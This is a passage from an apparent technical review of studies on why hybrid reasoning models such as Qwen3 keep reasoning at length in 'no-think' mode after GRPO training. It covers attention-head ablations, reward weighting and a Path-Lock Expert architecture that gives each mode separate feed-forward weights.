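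The researchers then disabled this attention in the 5% of heads that attended most to the empty block. Although the prompt still contained the block, the original model's state moved 78% of the way along the average think direction, and its next-word predictions moved 72% of the way toward those of think mode. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads moved both by about 3%, so a small group of heads accounts for most of the switch's effect.

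Training changed the output of some of the same heads. Zhu and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with that head's output from the trained model. Replacing the output of one head in layer 18 produced 44% of the full shift along the think direction. That head gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block, the second-highest share of any head in the model. In each of the three model sizes, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% of heads that attend most to the block.

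This suggests that training partly weakened the switch's effect inside the model instead of building a separate path around it. A log would still record "no-think", but the setting would have less effect. The head experiments measured internal states and predictions on recorded text, so they don't show how much of the model's accuracy depends on these heads.

The reward itself gives a possible reason for the change. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 256 training questions from the original model and split them into groups of five, as GRPO does. Within a group, GRPO gives each answer the weight

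A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and answers with a negative weight less likely. The researchers scored how think-like an answer was by comparing its probability under the original model after a think prompt and after a no-think prompt. Correct answers were slightly more think-like than wrong answers to the same question, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points on a scale where 50% is a typical answer. GRPO also gives the largest positive weight, +1.79, to an answer that is the only correct one in its group. These answers mostly come from hard questions and were the most think-like.

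A single training step on these answers moved the model's state toward thinking by 0.0075 of the gap between the modes. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each group, the step moved the state by 0.0022 in the opposite direction. The movement therefore depends on which answers receive higher rewards. One step can't establish what drove the whole training run, but the result shows how rewarding correct answers can undo a switch that isn't part of the reward. Liu and Honavar describe earlier training methods designed to prevent this by limiting the length of no-think answers.

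### Why one direction gives two different figures

For Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, Liu and Honavar removed 42 to 49% of the gain by subtracting drift along one direction. Zhu and colleagues removed only 22% by exchanging one direction, no more than they removed with their high-variance control. Several differences in method could explain the gap.

The two directions differ. Liu and Honavar compared different texts, each written in its own mode, so their direction includes the effects of wording and length as well as the switch. Zhu and colleagues excluded those effects by using the same text after two prompts. When they added a direction built from each mode's own text to the original model at layer 18, accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.60. This supports the idea that how the direction is built matters, although they didn't subtract that direction from the trained model.

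The interventions also handle the effect of the written text differently. Liu and Honavar subtract all of the average drift, including any part that arises because the trained model is processing a "wait" it has already written. In the exchange, the original model processes the same "wait", and its own state may shift toward thinking in response. The exchange would then put that shift back into the trained model. Liu and Honavar confirmed that text can cause such a shift by taking text written while they were adding v and running it through the model without adding anything. The state still moved toward thinking.

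The number of layers doesn't easily explain the gap. Liu and Honavar intervened at one layer and Zhu and colleagues at 35, so the exchange should have had the larger effect, but it had the smaller one. A constant shift may also do more damage than exchanging values computed from the same tokens. Repetition rose in the subtraction experiment, while every answer in the exchange experiment ended within its length limit.

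The difference could also be partly chance. The 22% is 9 answers out of a gain of 40, and its rough 95% interval, from below zero to about two-thirds of the gain, includes 42%. The studies also differed in their test problems and training settings. Testing both directions with both interventions on one trained model, with more answers per problem, would show which differences matter.

Neither study can establish how much leakage lies outside the direction or subspace it tested. In Liu and Honavar's experiment, the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B kept 58% of its gain after the subtraction. Even when they removed its entire average drift at layer 20, in every direction, accuracy was 32.5%, far above the original 17.8%. The remaining gain could be either new skill or reasoning that the average at one layer doesn't capture. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, widening the subspace from 8 to 16 directions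 raised the transferred share from 50% to 60%, so the result depends on how many directions are included.

The figures could also overestimate how much old reasoning returned. Suppose training teaches a model a new algebraic method that it can use only in a long answer. Removing the drift toward long reasoning would also remove the benefit of the new method, and the test would count that benefit as leakage. Both studies measure how much of the gain depends on a think-like state, which is different from how much the original model could already do. So neither the leakage ratio nor the 75% is an upper or lower bound on the old reasoning that returned.

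### Separating the modes by architecture

Better training data can reduce leakage. Wang and colleagues' best recipe used more examples and taught the model to reason before teaching it to switch, though both modes still used the same weights. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the recipe shortened no-think answers from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reduced the total number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522.

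*Path-Lock Expert* gives each mode its own copy of the feed-forward part of every transformer layer, while both modes share the attention and other parts. The last think or no-think token in the prompt selects the copy that every layer uses for the whole answer. Each training example changes only the selected copy and the shared parts. The model needs about 1.67 times the storage of an ordinary one but no more computation per token.

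In the main comparison, an ordinary model and a Path-Lock model both start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and are trained on think and no-think examples. The table shows their results with the switch set to no-think. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Ordinary | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
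| AIME24 | Path-Lock | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Ordinary | 46.0% | 2,514 | 5.34 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Path-Lock | 45.9% | 736 | 0.23 |
| MATH500 | Ordinary | 83.3% | 1,040 | 0.15 |
| MATH500 | Path-Lock | 82.4% | 702 | 0.05 |

Separate copies clearly reduced both length and reflection words in this model, with little or no loss of accuracy. The paper also reports a large gain over an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, but that comparison is less reliable. The paper describes the training data as identical, yet the ordinary model's MATH500 results (63.56% accuracy and 593 tokens) exactly match those Wang and colleagues published for their own recipe. The results probably come from that earlier model, which was trained on different data.

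A comparison with a specialist model is better evidence of separation. The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no training in following instructions, and trained one model only on no-think examples and a Path-Lock model on both think and no-think examples. On MATH500, the no-think specialist averaged 358 tokens and the Path-Lock model 368, with 0.02 reflection words per answer in each. On AIME24, they averaged 941 and 1,244 tokens, with 0.07 and 0.09 reflection words. Training on think examples therefore changed the Path-Lock model's direct answers very little.

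The results are less clear when the starting model already has both modes. From the hybrid Qwen3-4B, Path-Lock training raised no-think accuracy on AIME24 from 20.7% to 40.0% and cut reflection words from 2.54 to 0.39 per answer, but answers grew from 4,636 to 5,597 tokens. Another table in the same paper gives the original hybrid model 12,506 tokens and 0.17 reflection words on this test. Against those figures, answers became shorter and reflection words more frequent. No ordinary model was trained on the same data from this starting point, so the change in accuracy may have come from the data.

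Reflection words are a doubtful measure here because the researchers removed every no-think training example that contained one. A model could therefore learn to avoid "wait" while still reasoning at length. On AIME24, the Path-Lock version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes 4,101 tokens with the switch set to no-think, about as many as the 4,062 that Qwen3-8B wrote when Wang and colleagues concluded that its switch was leaking.

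*Path-Lock Expert* reports only behavior and does not test the internal state. It tentatively attributes the remaining leakage to the shared attention. Head experiments by Zhu and colleagues make this plausible, since they show that attention heads carry the effect of Qwen3's switch. In a Path-Lock model, the control token can affect the answer both by selecting a feed-forward copy and by remaining in the prompt, where attention can use it. A tester could separate these effects by keeping the token fixed and selecting the other copy by hand.

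The design also starts with two identical copies of the feed-forward weights, so the no-think copy inherits whatever reasoning ability those weights contain. Path-Lock training used written examples, with no reward for correct answers. Later training the no-think mode with such a reward would change both the no-think copy and the shared attention, so a developer would need to repeat the audit to check whether long reasoning had returned.
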